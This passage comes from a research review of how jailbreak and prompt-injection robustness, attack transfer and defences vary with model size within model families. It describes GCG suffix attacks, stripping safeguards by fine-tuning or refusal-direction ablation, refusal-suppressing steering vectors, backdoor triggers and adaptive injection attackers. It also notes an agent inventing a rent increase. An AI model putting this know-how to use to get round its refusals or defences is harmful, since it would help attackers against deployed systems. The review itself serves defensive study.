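The rise with GCG depends heavily on the 32B model. At 14B, GCG did worse than a plain request. Persuasive rewording did worse than a plain request at every size and showed no trend above 7B. Pal's near-constant shift doesn't hold here either. Adding GCG's effect at 14B, in log-odds, to the 32B model's rate with plain requests predicts 34% with GCG, far below the measured 55.3%.

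Some of the paper's figures may also be wrong. Its results for two different attacks, a transferred version of GCG and a search method called TAP, are identical to two decimal places for all five models, which looks like a copying error. This doesn't affect the main GCG column, but those results should be replicated before anyone bases a theory on them.

### Smaller safety classifiers

Developers and companies that deploy models often add a safety classifier, a separate model that labels requests as safe or unsafe. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) found that the smaller classifier was more accurate in both families that had two sizes from the same generation.

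| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 59.9% | 57.6% | 64.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 48.4% | 21.8% | 97.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 62.4% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 54.7% | 32.2% | 95.9% |

Overall accuracy is misleading because 65% of the test prompts were harmful. A program that labelled every prompt unsafe would have been 65% accurate, higher than all four classifiers. The smaller Llama Guard did well mainly because it flagged more prompts of both kinds, including over a third of the harmless ones. If accuracy on harmful prompts and accuracy on harmless prompts counted equally, the two Llama Guard models would score about 61% and 60%. A different flagging threshold could explain most of their apparent difference in skill.

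ShieldGemma is a better example of a smaller classifier doing well, since the 2B version caught many more harmful prompts than the 9B version and wrongly flagged only slightly more harmless ones. But Young also tried the 2B version with seven instruction templates, and its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%, a much wider range than the gap between the two versions. Young did not repeat this test with the 9B version.

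On 145 newly written prompts, ShieldGemma 2B's accuracy fell further than ShieldGemma 9B's, to 27.6% compared with 29.7% for the larger model. For ShieldGemma, this doesn't support Young's suggestion that small classifiers may generalise better because they memorise less of their training data. The smaller Llama Guard kept a large lead over the larger one on the new prompts (51.0% against 24.8%), as one would expect of a classifier that flags more requests.

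### Why the studies disagree

Size range can't be the main reason Pal's results disagree with those in *HarmBench*. Pal suggests that it explains part of the disagreement, because most of the models in *HarmBench* had at least 7B parameters while several of Pal's had 3B or fewer. But most of the fall in Pal's results happened above 7B for Qwen and somewhere between 3B and 70B for Llama, largely within the range where *HarmBench* found no effect. Size range does help to explain why vulnerability in *JailBound* can rise with size in one part of a family and fall in another. A study with only two sizes could find either trend, depending on which two it included.

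The type of attack probably matters more. Pal used published jailbreaks, which developers can include in their post-training data, and a larger model may learn more from those examples. An optimised attack searches for weaknesses that remain in a particular model, so its success depends on how well the search works on that model as well as on how well the model refuses, as the 32B Qwen result shows. Tests with published jailbreaks can therefore make a large model look safer than it would be against a determined attacker with access to its parameters.

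Post-training may determine whether larger models resist attacks better than smaller ones. The DeepSeek models complied with 34–42% of plain requests, so their refusal training was evidently weak. A larger model with little refusal training is better able to follow an attacker's instructions but no more inclined to refuse them. The Qwen2.5 and Llama models in Pal's study refused most plain requests, and there the larger models resisted better. Howe and colleagues' controlled training experiments fit this account, since size alone did not reliably make models robust but larger models learned more from each adversarial example. The two gpt-oss models are a possible counterexample, although resisting injected instructions is a different skill from refusing a harmful request.

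The studies also define success differently. Mazeika and colleagues count any clear attempt at the harmful task, even if the model does it badly, while Pal counts only replies that do what the request asks. Pal's stricter rule should make weak models look safer, so it can't explain why Pal found small models more vulnerable. But success rates can differ far more between judging methods than between model sizes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates for jailbreaks written in less widely spoken languages of 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a language model as the judge.

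The evidence suggests that the largest model in a recent, well-trained family usually resists fixed jailbreaks better than the family's small models do, perhaps by a factor of two to four. Among models below about 10B parameters, the evidence doesn't establish whether larger models resist them better or worse. For optimised attacks, the results are too inconsistent to predict a large model's attack success rate from a small one's.

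### When an equal failure rate means more harm

Even a perfect prediction of a larger model's failure rate would not show how useful its harmful answers are. *HarmBench* counts an attack as successful if the model writes a program for secretly recording keystrokes, whether or not the program works. Copyright requests are an exception, because the model has to reproduce the protected text. Attacks using these requests succeeded more often on the largest models, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to smaller models being unable to reproduce the text.

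Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, try to measure refusal and ability together. They ask a model hundreds of questions about biological weapons and record how often it complies. They then give it a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, made up of harmless questions that models rarely refuse. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough score for dangerous capability:

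dangerous capability = compliance rate × knowledge accuracy

Knowledge accuracy in the Llama 3 family rose from about 55% at 1B to 85% at 405B. If both models complied with 4% of dangerous requests, multiplying compliance by accuracy would give the small model a score of 2.2% and the large one 3.4%, about one and a half times as much. This ratio understates the difference in knowledge, because guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy. After subtracting that 25%, the large model's accuracy is about twice the small model's.

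Most of the original models' scores stayed below 5% and did not rise much with size. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that refusal improved roughly as fast as knowledge. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, complying much more often than the other Llama models. Testing only the smaller Llama models would not have revealed this.

The differences grew much larger when the researchers removed the models' safeguards, either by training them on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers or by editing out the internal signal associated with refusal. Some models then complied with up to 95% of dangerous requests. At that rate, the formula gives 52% for the 1B model and 81% for the 405B model. Anyone who can download the parameters can attempt this, so in open-weight families a small model's high refusal rate is weak evidence that a larger model is safe.

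The score is a proxy that assumes a model knows as much about the dangerous questions it answers as about the harmless ones in the test. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it may overestimate the danger if this assumption is false. It could also understate the gap between small and large models, because a person trying to build a weapon needs a model to plan, find errors and adapt advice to their situation, and small models may fall further behind at those tasks than on multiple-choice questions.

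## Whether the same attacks break both models

Two models can fail equally often but on different prompts, so a researcher who has found jailbreaks that work on a small model also needs to know whether they work on a larger model in the same family. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that even models with the same size, architecture and post-training often broke on different prompts. These models were far more alike than commercial models in the same family.

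### Repeating a pretraining run

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of models from the research institute Ai2. It covers 25 data recipes, each a choice of text sources, filtering and mixing. For each recipe, Ai2 pretrained a 1B model three times with different random seeds, which set the model's initial parameters and the order in which it sees the data. Chang and colleagues then produced 150 models by post-training each of these 75 models twice, changing only the order of the examples. The post-training included refusal training.

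The researchers sent every model 3,212 harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks and sampled 20 replies to each. A judge model, WildGuard, labelled each reply as a refusal or not, which gave every model a failure rate on every prompt. They then correlated each pair of models' failure rates across the prompts. A high correlation means that both models tend to fail most on the same prompts, even if one fails more often overall.

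Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of each failure rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. The researchers corrected for this by measuring each model's reliability, ρ, which is how well its failure rates in one half of the replies match those in the other half (adjusted to the full 20 replies). They then divided the raw correlation r by the reliabilities of models a and b:

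corrected r = r / √(ρ_a · ρ_b)

For one data recipe, two post-trained copies of the same pretraining run had an average raw correlation of 0.930. Each copy's reliability was about 0.945, so the corrected correlation is 0.930 / 0.945, or 0.984. The table compares post-trained copies of the same pretraining run with models from separate runs.

| Measure | Same pretraining run | Separate runs, same data | Separate runs, different data |
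|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | 0.984 | 0.811 | 0.779 |
| The same, without template and request effects | 0.946 | 0.421 | 0.365 |
| Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |

Most of the disagreement came from repeating the pretraining run, and changing the data as well added little. Copies of one run agreed more closely than separate runs did for all 25 data recipes.

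The 0.811 partly reflects how difficult the prompts are for any model, since all the models tend to refuse the plainest requests and fail under the strongest jailbreaks. The second row of the table excludes this effect. It uses 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 jailbreak templates. Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, leaving only how well each combination worked on each model. These remaining effects still matched almost completely between copies of one run, but much less between separate runs.

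The order of attacks also changed between runs. Of the 91 templates, the same one was the most successful on both models in 67% of pairs when the models were copies of the same run, but in only 27% when they came from separate runs with the same data. Some of these changes were between nearly tied templates, but when one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points, a separate run still reversed the order 25% of the time, compared with 2% for a copy. The best attack on a small model may therefore not be the best attack on a sibling.

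A list of attacks that work on one model still has some use on another. The table counts a jailbreak as reliable if it worked at least nine times in ten. The published rates imply that about 22% of the prompts were reliable on a typical model, so two models with unrelated weaknesses would share only about 22% of their reliable jailbreaks. Separate runs actually shared 61%. Only about 0.2% of prompts were reliable on one model but worked at most one time in ten on a separate run with the same data.

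### Similar rates, different weaknesses

A model's data seems to affect how often it breaks more than it affects which prompts break it. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in average failure rates to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of the post-training examples. These shares are very uncertain, and the range for the data recipe is 12% to 70%. With a different judge, the pretraining run accounted for about half of the variation and the data recipe for less than a quarter.

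The models' failure rates were close together. For the main data recipe, twelve models from three pretraining runs all had average failure rates between 46% and 51%. However, the prompts that broke a model were distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. When Chang and colleagues matched each of 75 models to the most similar model in a second set, the match was always the copy from the same run. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still found that copy 98% of the time.

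Reusing the same random seed made the models only slightly more similar. The researchers repeated one pretraining run twice, with the same initial parameters and data order. The original and the two repeats had an average corrected correlation of 0.844 with one another, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds. Tiny differences in how graphics processors add numbers apparently made the runs diverge. Even a developer that repeated its own training exactly would probably get a model with somewhat different weaknesses.

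The study's judge often counted refusals as failures. The average failure rate across the 150 models was 53% according to the judge, but 28% after a correction based on human labels. These errors could exaggerate the agreement between copies, since copies write similar replies and the judge could make the same mistake on both. Two of the authors therefore labelled 1,200 replies from four models without knowing which model had written each. By their labels, copies still agreed more than separate runs did, with an uncorrected correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.48.

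### What this implies for siblings

Models in the same family that were pretrained separately normally differ in size too. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that such models would share fewer weaknesses than models from a single pretraining run, even if their overall failure rates matched. Using the same pretraining data for both models would be little reason to expect them to share more weaknesses.

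Shared post-training could be a better explanation. All 150 models learned to refuse from the same examples, which may partly explain why even models with different pretraining data had a correlation of 0.779. Replacing the safety examples with other public data for both models in each pair barely changed the gap between copies and separate runs. But this result doesn't show how much two models would agree if their safety training differed, as it does between models from different developers.

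Some products do share a pretraining run, such as Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, or a model and its quantised copy. Ignoring any outer safeguards, attacks should transfer better between such models than between separately pretrained siblings. Even for these products, 0.984 is probably too high an estimate, because the copies in the study differed only in the order of their post-training examples, whereas these products may have quite different post-training.

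All the models in this study also failed at roughly similar rates. When a larger model in the same family fails much less often, fewer of the small model's attacks can transfer to it, as happened with Haiku and Opus in Gray Swan's competition.

Applying the results to commercial tiers requires a large extrapolation, because the largest models in the study have 1B parameters. Chang and colleagues repeated the comparison at 150M and 300M and again found that copies agreed more than separate runs, but each of these comparisons used models of a single size. The gap between copies and separate runs was 0.20 at 150M, 0.21 at 300M and 0.17 at 1B. When the judge labelled replies as harmful or harmless, instead of as refusals or not, the gap was much larger at 1B than at 150M, so the smaller refusal gap at 1B is not good evidence that separate runs become more alike as models grow.

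A secondary analysis compared models of different sizes. The researchers tested models from their main data recipe against OLMo 2 1B, an Ai2 model with similar pretraining data and nearly the same post-training. The corrected correlation was 0.67 for the 1B models, 0.44 for the 300M models and 0.32 for the 150M models. This suggests that related models of different sizes share fewer weaknesses than those of equal size. However, by the judge's scoring, the 150M models failed on 78% of the jailbreaks, which left less variation between prompts to correlate. The comparison also uses only one larger model, so it is weak evidence about how agreement changes with size.

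### Why attacks transfer at all

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) report that jailbreaks transfer between models partly because the models process text in similar ways. They tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, from 0.5B to 70B parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and ran every prompt ten times on each model. A judge scored the replies from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help they gave.

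To measure similarity, the researchers used 10,000 harmless instructions. A model represents each instruction internally as a long list of numbers, and instructions that it processes alike have similar lists. For every instruction, Angell and colleagues found the 100 others with the closest lists in each model. The similarity of two models is the number of these neighbour links that they have in common, divided by the number that appear in either:

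similarity = |G_a ∩ G_b| / |G_a ∪ G_b|

Here G_a and G_b are the two models' sets of links. A similarity of 0.33 means the models share about half of their neighbours, and the researchers rarely saw values above 0.5.

They then checked how well a jailbreak's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed at least once in ten tries on another. The predictions were good for all pairs of very similar models but mixed for less similar pairs. Similarity and transfer were more closely linked among models with at least 14B parameters, so attack transfer might become easier to predict as models grow. But only six of the models are that large, and three of them are successive versions of Llama 70B, so the pattern could partly reflect that one line of models.

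The analysis averages the results for transfer in both directions, so it doesn't show whether attacks transfer from small to large models as easily as from large to small. It also measures whether stronger jailbreaks are more likely to succeed on the second model, but not how many succeed.

A later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), reports that jailbreaks asking the model to play a character transfer far more often than those that hide the request in a cipher. It proposes that this is because ordinary language draws on what models have in common, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. The capability floor may also contribute, since a small model that can't decode a cipher is safe from the attack, but a larger model in the same family may not be.

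Chang and colleagues' study of their models' internals helps explain why similar models still differ. They examined each model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average internal activity on harmful and on harmless instructions. Removing this direction from a model disables most of its refusals. The directions in separately pretrained models looked unrelated at first, partly because each network arranges its internal numbers differently. After the researchers aligned these arrangements, a direction taken from another run worked at least half as well as a model's own in 11 of 12 cases. Separate runs therefore seem to learn similar ways of refusing.

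The refusal signal can still be strong in one model and weak in another on the same prompt. Chang and colleagues edited models so that the signal on each prompt had the same relative strength as in a model from a separate run. Models from separate runs agree less than copies do, and this change alone closed about 49% of that gap. Two models in the same family could therefore process ordinary text similarly but be vulnerable to different jailbreaks, because their refusal signals respond differently to them. Angell and colleagues' similarity measure would probably miss this difference, since it uses only harmless instructions.

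### What distillation changes

Angell and colleagues also tested whether making two models more similar makes attacks transfer better. They trained a student model on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To keep the student from losing its safety training, they added 5,120 examples of its own refusals. The student never saw the teacher's response to a harmful request. They did this with three pairs, each from two different families:

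- Llama 3.1 8B as the teacher of Qwen2.5 7B
- Qwen2.5 7B as the teacher of Llama 3.2 3B
- Gemma 2 27B as the teacher of Qwen2.5 14B

Similarity rose in all three pairs. For the Gemma and Qwen pair it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the models agreed on roughly 59 of every 100 neighbours instead of 44. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more likely to work on the teacher, both in the existing set and among new ones the researchers optimised against the student.

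This is better evidence of a cause than the correlation across 20 models, but it comes from only three pairs, each trained once. Training also changes which jailbreaks are strong on the student, which could affect the results even if the teacher's identity didn't matter. To check this, researchers could train the same student on a third model's answers and see whether transfer to the original target rises just as much.

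The result suggests that a small model distilled from a larger one can come to share more of the larger model's weaknesses without learning any of its refusals. Attacks found on the distilled model should then be more useful against the larger model than attacks found on a separately trained model. The two models' failure rates could still be very different, because the small model may refuse much less often.

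The effect may be smaller within a family, however. When Angell and colleagues distilled a Llama 3 8B model into a 3B one, the similarity between the two models barely changed. They suggest that a small model's capacity limits how similar it can become, and that small models in a family are often already distilled or trained on the same data. If so, models in the same family may start out fairly similar, and more distillation adds little. They report this only as a control experiment on similarity and give no figures for attack transfer.

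Developers can also distil their own models much more thoroughly than by a single pass through 52,000 answers. A student that learns from the teacher's probabilities throughout pretraining might become much more similar to the teacher, but nobody has published a comparable test of a commercial pair. Attacks could plausibly transfer at a high rate between Google's distilled Gemini models and their teachers, but that is a prediction from three experiments on other models.

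### Attacks moved from large models to small ones

In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) tested whether jailbreaks made on large models also work on very small ones. They created jailbreaks for 50 harmful goals on Llama 3 70B, Qwen1.5 72B and Phi-3-medium, then tried them on six models with between 125M and 1B parameters. Transfer rates depended heavily on the attack method. They were as high as 88% for GCG, which searches for a suffix to add to the prompt. For AutoDAN, which evolves whole prompts by repeated selection, the highest rate was 53% and most were below 20%.

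Transfer also varied by topic and model pair. Prompts about violence from Llama 3 70B and Phi-3-medium transferred 70–90% of the time to the two most susceptible small models, OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M. Similar prompts from Qwen1.5 72B often transferred less than 20% of the time to the same two models.

Shared weaknesses may explain little of the high rates. OPT-125M is a 2022 model without refusal training, so it might answer many of the requests unsafely even without a jailbreak. GCG leaves the original request in plain words, which could be why its attacks appear to transfer so well. Cai and colleagues compared the jailbreaks with harmless prompts, but comparing them with the same harmful requests without a jailbreak would be more informative.

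The low rates are also hard to interpret. The paper describes the transfer rate as the share of successful attacks on the large model that also work on the small one. But its formula divides the number of attacks that work on both models by the number of all attacks. If the researchers used the formula, AutoDAN's low rates could simply mean that it seldom broke the large models.

Cai and colleagues wanted to build a defence, so the reason for the unsafe replies matters less. Before a prompt reaches the large model, a small one writes 20 draft replies, and a safety classifier checks them. The system blocks the prompt if the classifier flags at least four drafts as unsafe. Using OPT-125M as the small model reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 57% for GCG but only 8% for AutoDAN, compared with running the same classifier on the prompt alone. Both methods allowed 98% of harmless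 prompts.

A small model that never refused could work well in this system, because its output would reveal the intent of a disguised request, so the defence's success is not evidence that the same attacks break small and large models. None of the pairs came from the same generation of the same model family either. The closest were Llama 3 70B with Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen1.5 72B with Qwen2.5 0.5B.

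## Whether defences found on small models work on large ones

Researchers usually develop defences on small models because training them is cheaper. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained the same defence into an 8B model in under half an hour and a 70B model in seven hours, both on eight high-end graphics processors. In published tests, a defence that helps a small model usually helps a larger one too. But the larger model can still fail far more often than the small one, and the defence can reduce its performance on ordinary tasks more. Nearly all of these tests use open-weight models, and few include an attacker who adapts to the defence.

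### Adversarial training at different sizes

In adversarial training, developers attack a model, add the attacks to its training data with the correct answers, and repeat. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of this training across an unusually wide range of model sizes. The researchers turned models from the Pythia family (7.6M to 11.6B parameters) and the Qwen2.5 family (0.5B to 14B) into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam or judging whether a film review is positive. The attacker adds a short string to a text and succeeds if the model then misclassifies it. The test excludes texts the model had already misclassified, which keeps errors due to low ability from being counted as low robustness.

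Before adversarial training, larger models resisted attacks better on some tasks but not others. On film reviews, the suffix-search attack GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7B parameters was easier to fool than one with 124M, and on a task about word length, size made no clear difference. Among the Qwen2.5 classifiers, size appeared to help on two of four tasks.

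The exception was StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests that Howe and colleagues gave to the chat versions of Qwen2.5. On these requests, robustness to GCG rose steadily with size, which they attribute to the chat models' earlier safety training. The true gain may be even larger, because they attacked each model only on requests it had already refused. The 0.5B model refused only 56% of the full set, presumably the easiest requests to refuse, while the 14B model refused 98%. The rise in robustness conflicts with *JailBound*, in which the 14B model was easier to break than the 0.5B one. *JailBound* used long, readable prompts, which a very small model may not follow well enough for the attack to work.

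Howe and colleagues then ran adversarial training on the classifiers, adding 200 new attacks against the current model in each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing overall because each round required more. A small-model trial would therefore understate a large model's robustness if both were trained on the same number of examples, but overstate it if both were trained with the same amount of computing.

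Part of the larger models' advantage existed before adversarial training, which neither widened nor narrowed that initial lead. The improvement measured on a small model may therefore be a reasonable guide to the improvement on a large one, even when the final rates differ.

Results on small models were less predictive of how well the training would protect against other attacks. When the attacker placed the string slightly before the end of the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while some small ones stopped improving. When the attacker placed it at the start, training did not reliably protect any model. Training on a weak attack with random strings, by contrast, lowered GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75% but helped large models less, so a trial on small models would have overstated the benefit of this low-compute defence.

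Howe and colleagues also compared what attackers and defenders have to spend. They estimated the computing A that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent an amount D on adversarial training. They fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes, which means that

A ∝ D^s

where s is the slope of the line. The slope was below 1 at every size. If it were 0.5, for example, doubling the training would raise the attacker's cost by only 41% (2^0.5 = 1.41), so an attacker who also doubled their spending would come out ahead. The lines for larger models were higher, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this continues. A small-model trial would then make adversarial training look like a worse investment than it is for a large model. But part of the difference is simply that each query to a large model costs more, and an attacker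 could avoid some of that cost by developing attacks on a smaller sibling.

### An injection defence on 8B and 70B models

Developers can also train a model to ignore injected instructions. Chen and colleagues note that academics had mostly tested such defences on models of about 8B parameters. When they tried SecAlign, a leading defence, on Llama 3.3 70B, they found a serious problem.

SecAlign takes an instruction and some text to apply it to, such as a request for a recipe and the name of a dish, and inserts a second, unrelated instruction into the text. It then trains the model to prefer a reply to the first instruction over a reply to the second. After this training, no injection succeeded against the 70B model in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, but the model completed only 6.2% of the ordinary tasks, down from 59.8%. SecAlign always put the injected instruction at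 the end, and the model had apparently learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own request.

Chen and colleagues' improved version, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the injections at the start and uses the model's own replies as training examples. With it, the 70B model completed 84.5% of the tasks, and injections succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7% without a defence.

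SecAlign lowered the 70B model's score on a general test of reply quality by 5.5 percentage points but the 8B model's by only 0.5, so tests on the 8B model could easily have missed the problem. A weak model may also have no agent skills to lose. *DefenseComposer* (2026) reports that, with or without Meta-SecAlign, Llama 3.1 8B completed 2 of 40 ordinary AgentDojo tasks and no attack succeeded. In one run, the undefended model failed to open a landlord's notice and then made up a rent increase. Tests on a model this weak can't show whether a defence works or how much it reduces the model's abilities. Newer small models are better test subjects. Qwen3 4B completed 43% of the AgentDojo tasks before Meta-SecAlign training and 42% after it.

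Chen and colleagues also attacked both Llama models with GCG, optimising a separate suffix for each of 208 examples. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 28.8% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

Both defences helped at both sizes, but with Meta-SecAlign the 70B model failed more than twice as often as the 8B one. A researcher who had tested only the 8B model would have underestimated how often the 70B model fails with this defence.

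The log-odds method from the jailbreak comparisons errs in the other direction here. Meta-SecAlign lowered the 8B model's log-odds of failure by 3.24. Applying the same shift to the undefended 70B model predicts a failure rate of 67%, well above the measured 47.1%. However, the undefended 70B model resisted only four of the 208 attacks, so its log-odds, and therefore the prediction, are imprecise. The two defences ranked in the same order at both sizes, but the gap between them at each size is small enough that it could be due to chance.

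The 70B model was more vulnerable, possibly because it is better at following instructions. Chen and colleagues found that the most capable of three undefended Llama models had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark they compared. But the 8B and 70B models in the table come from different Llama releases, and they used different training settings for each, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

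### Attackers who adapt

The choice of attack can matter more than the size of the model. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign and their own defence, also called SecOPD, on Qwen3.6 27B. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 5.5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 4.7% against SecOPD. They then used a different benchmark and PISmith, which trains a separate attacking model against each target. Given ten tries at each example, PISmith succeeded 94.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, 9.0% against SecOPD and 97.9% with no defence.

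A defence can therefore appear to transfer from a small model to a large one in a test with fixed attacks, yet fail at both sizes against an attacker who adapts. In Chen and colleagues' tests with fixed attacks, Meta-SecAlign reduced the attack success rate on one benchmark to 4–7% on models from 4B to 109B parameters. Without the PISmith result, this would look like excellent evidence that the defence transfers.

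In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) got better results by training on much stronger attacks. An attacking model repeatedly tried to improve each injection, and the defended model learned from the best attempts. With this defence, an adaptive attacker given 800 tries at each AgentDojo task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against Qwen3.6 27B, compared with 78.8% for Meta-SecAlign. The other model in *SecPO*, Llama 3.1 8B, belongs to a different family, so the results don't show how the defence's effectiveness varies with model size within a family.

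The same team released its training injections so that others can reuse them without paying to generate new ones. To test cheaply whether defences transfer, researchers could similarly find injections on a small model and train a larger model in the same family on them. The larger model would probably still need training on some attacks found on it directly, because even very similar models often fail on different prompts.

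### Defences outside the model

A defence that works outside the model should depend less on the model's size. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) describes a defence for models that write Verilog, a language for designing chips. It protects against backdoors planted in training, which make the model write harmful code when a request contains a trigger. Without the defence, the average attack success rate rose from 78.6% for the 0.5B Qwen2.5-Coder model to 94.2% for the 14B one, perhaps because larger models memorise the backdoor better. With the defence, which uses a separate 0.6B model to process the request, the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

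This is some of the clearest evidence that defences transfer within a single family, and it covers a 28-fold range of sizes. But the backdoors were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew about the 0.6B model could try to design a trigger that gets past it.

Developers can also defend a model by changing the prompt. *INFUSE* reports tests of three such defences on five models. Separating untrusted text from instructions with delimiters reduced attack success on all five, but how much each defence improved security and impaired ordinary work depended on the model. The comparison covers only seven tasks for four of the models, so it supports little more than the claim that delimiters usually help.

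### Moving a steering vector to a larger model

Some researchers transfer the defence itself, instead of repeating its training on the larger model. They use a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes a model towards or away from some behaviour. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers h, called its activations. To find a steering vector v, researchers usually average the activations on prompts that show the behaviour and subtract the average on prompts that don't. While the model runs, they then replace h with

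h + αv

where α sets the strength of the push. A negative α pushes the other way. The refusal direction that Chang and colleagues removed from their models is a vector of this kind.

A small model's vector doesn't fit a larger model, because the larger model's lists are longer. At each layer, Gemma 2 2B uses 2,304 numbers and Gemma 2 9B uses 3,584. Researchers get around this in three steps:

1. They run the same texts through both models and record the activations.
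2. They fit a matrix that predicts the large model's activations from the small model's.
3. They multiply the small model's vector by this matrix and add the result to the large model's activations.

The idea of applying a small model's methods to larger ones goes back at least to 2023, when *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* reported moving a steering method from GPT-2 large to models of up to 6B parameters.

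In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) used a simpler map, a matrix fitted to the numbers that each model uses to score 100,000 possible output tokens. They didn't need to run any text through the models to fit it. They moved vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, from Llama 3 1B and 3B to the 8B model. In most cases, the moved vectors had similar effects to the 8B model's own vectors.

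However, Lee and colleagues measured how likely the model was to choose one of two given answers, which is much easier to shift than behaviour under attack. Their example of a refusal question is whether there is a God, and the answer they count as a refusal is that the model has no personal beliefs. A vector that makes this answer more likely may do little to stop a jailbreak.

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) took a vector that suppresses refusal in Gemma 2 2B, transferred it to the 9B model, and tested it on harmful requests. It worked about as well as a vector from the 9B model itself. This shows that an attack can transfer from a small model to a larger one, and steering in the opposite direction might work as a defence. But each point in their comparison is based on only 15 responses.

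The most striking result comes from Oozeer and colleagues (2025), who studied models with a planted backdoor. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that a vector from a 0.5B Qwen model cut the backdoor's trigger rate from about 100% to under 5% in a 1.5B Qwen model and a 3B Llama model. Only the two Qwen models belong to the same family, and the larger is only three times the size of the smaller. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues mainly used a more complex, nonlinear map to transfer the vectors between models, and trained it on the same data they had used to find the vectors. The method may therefore work less well for behaviours that data doesn't cover.

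Upadhyay and colleagues, who include Oozeer, cite these results to support their proposal to require AI companies to release small public versions of frontier models. They expect a vector found in a 1B model to work in a 70B or even a 700B model. That goes far beyond the evidence, and Bello and colleagues treat the size gap at which transfer fails as an open question.

### A harder test of moved vectors

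Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tested larger models and more realistic behaviour. They gave models harmful requests that required a tool, such as filtering out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods, and recorded whether the model proposed a harmful action. They used the results to find a vector associated with unsafe actions in each small model, then transferred it to a larger model in the same family using a map fitted only to harmless tasks. The table shows the change in the rate of unsafe actions, in percentage points.

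| Small and large model | Moved vector, pushing towards safety | Moved vector, pushing towards harm | Large model's own vector, pushing towards harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B and 27B | not tested | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B and 14B | −7.7 | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | −35.2 | +27.5 | +76.8 |

Bonás and colleagues tried the push towards safety in two pairs, and it worked in both. It also did little harm to ordinary tool use, which changed by less than three percentage points across all their interventions. But the size of the effect is very uncertain. For the Llama 70B model, the reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on which language model judged the replies, and no human checked the labels.

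One control also raises doubts about what the moved vectors capture. Bonás and colleagues made another vector after shuffling the labels that marked which requests had led to unsafe actions. In the Llama 70B model, this vector increased unsafe actions by 46.5 points, more than the real one did. Random vectors had almost no effect, so the shuffled vector must have kept something that disrupts the model's caution. Some of the transfer may therefore have little to do with what the vectors captured about unsafe behaviour in the small model.

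For Qwen, the small model's vector worked far better than the large model's own. This is probably because the 27B model rarely behaved unsafely, which left few examples to learn from. If so, small models could be most useful where the large model's failures are too rare to study directly.

Outside researchers can't use this method on a closed commercial model, because they need the large model's activations to fit the map. The model's developers can use it, but they can also look for a steering vector in the large model directly, and neither approach was consistently better. The largest size gap in these steering experiments is about ninefold. None of the reported tests included an attacker searching for prompts that defeat the steered model.

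### Choosing training data on a small model

Many defences are choices about training data, such as adding refusals or removing dangerous material. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested how well small models predict the effects of such choices on a larger one. They trained models of several sizes, from 40M to 760M parameters, on each of ten datasets. They then measured each model's loss on six test sets, where a lower loss means the model predicts the text better.

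The datasets that gave a 57M model a low loss generally did the same for the 760M model, although the 57M model took 175 times less compute to train. The 40M models, which took 370 times less, predicted the 760M model's results poorly on two of the six test sets, both question-answering sets.

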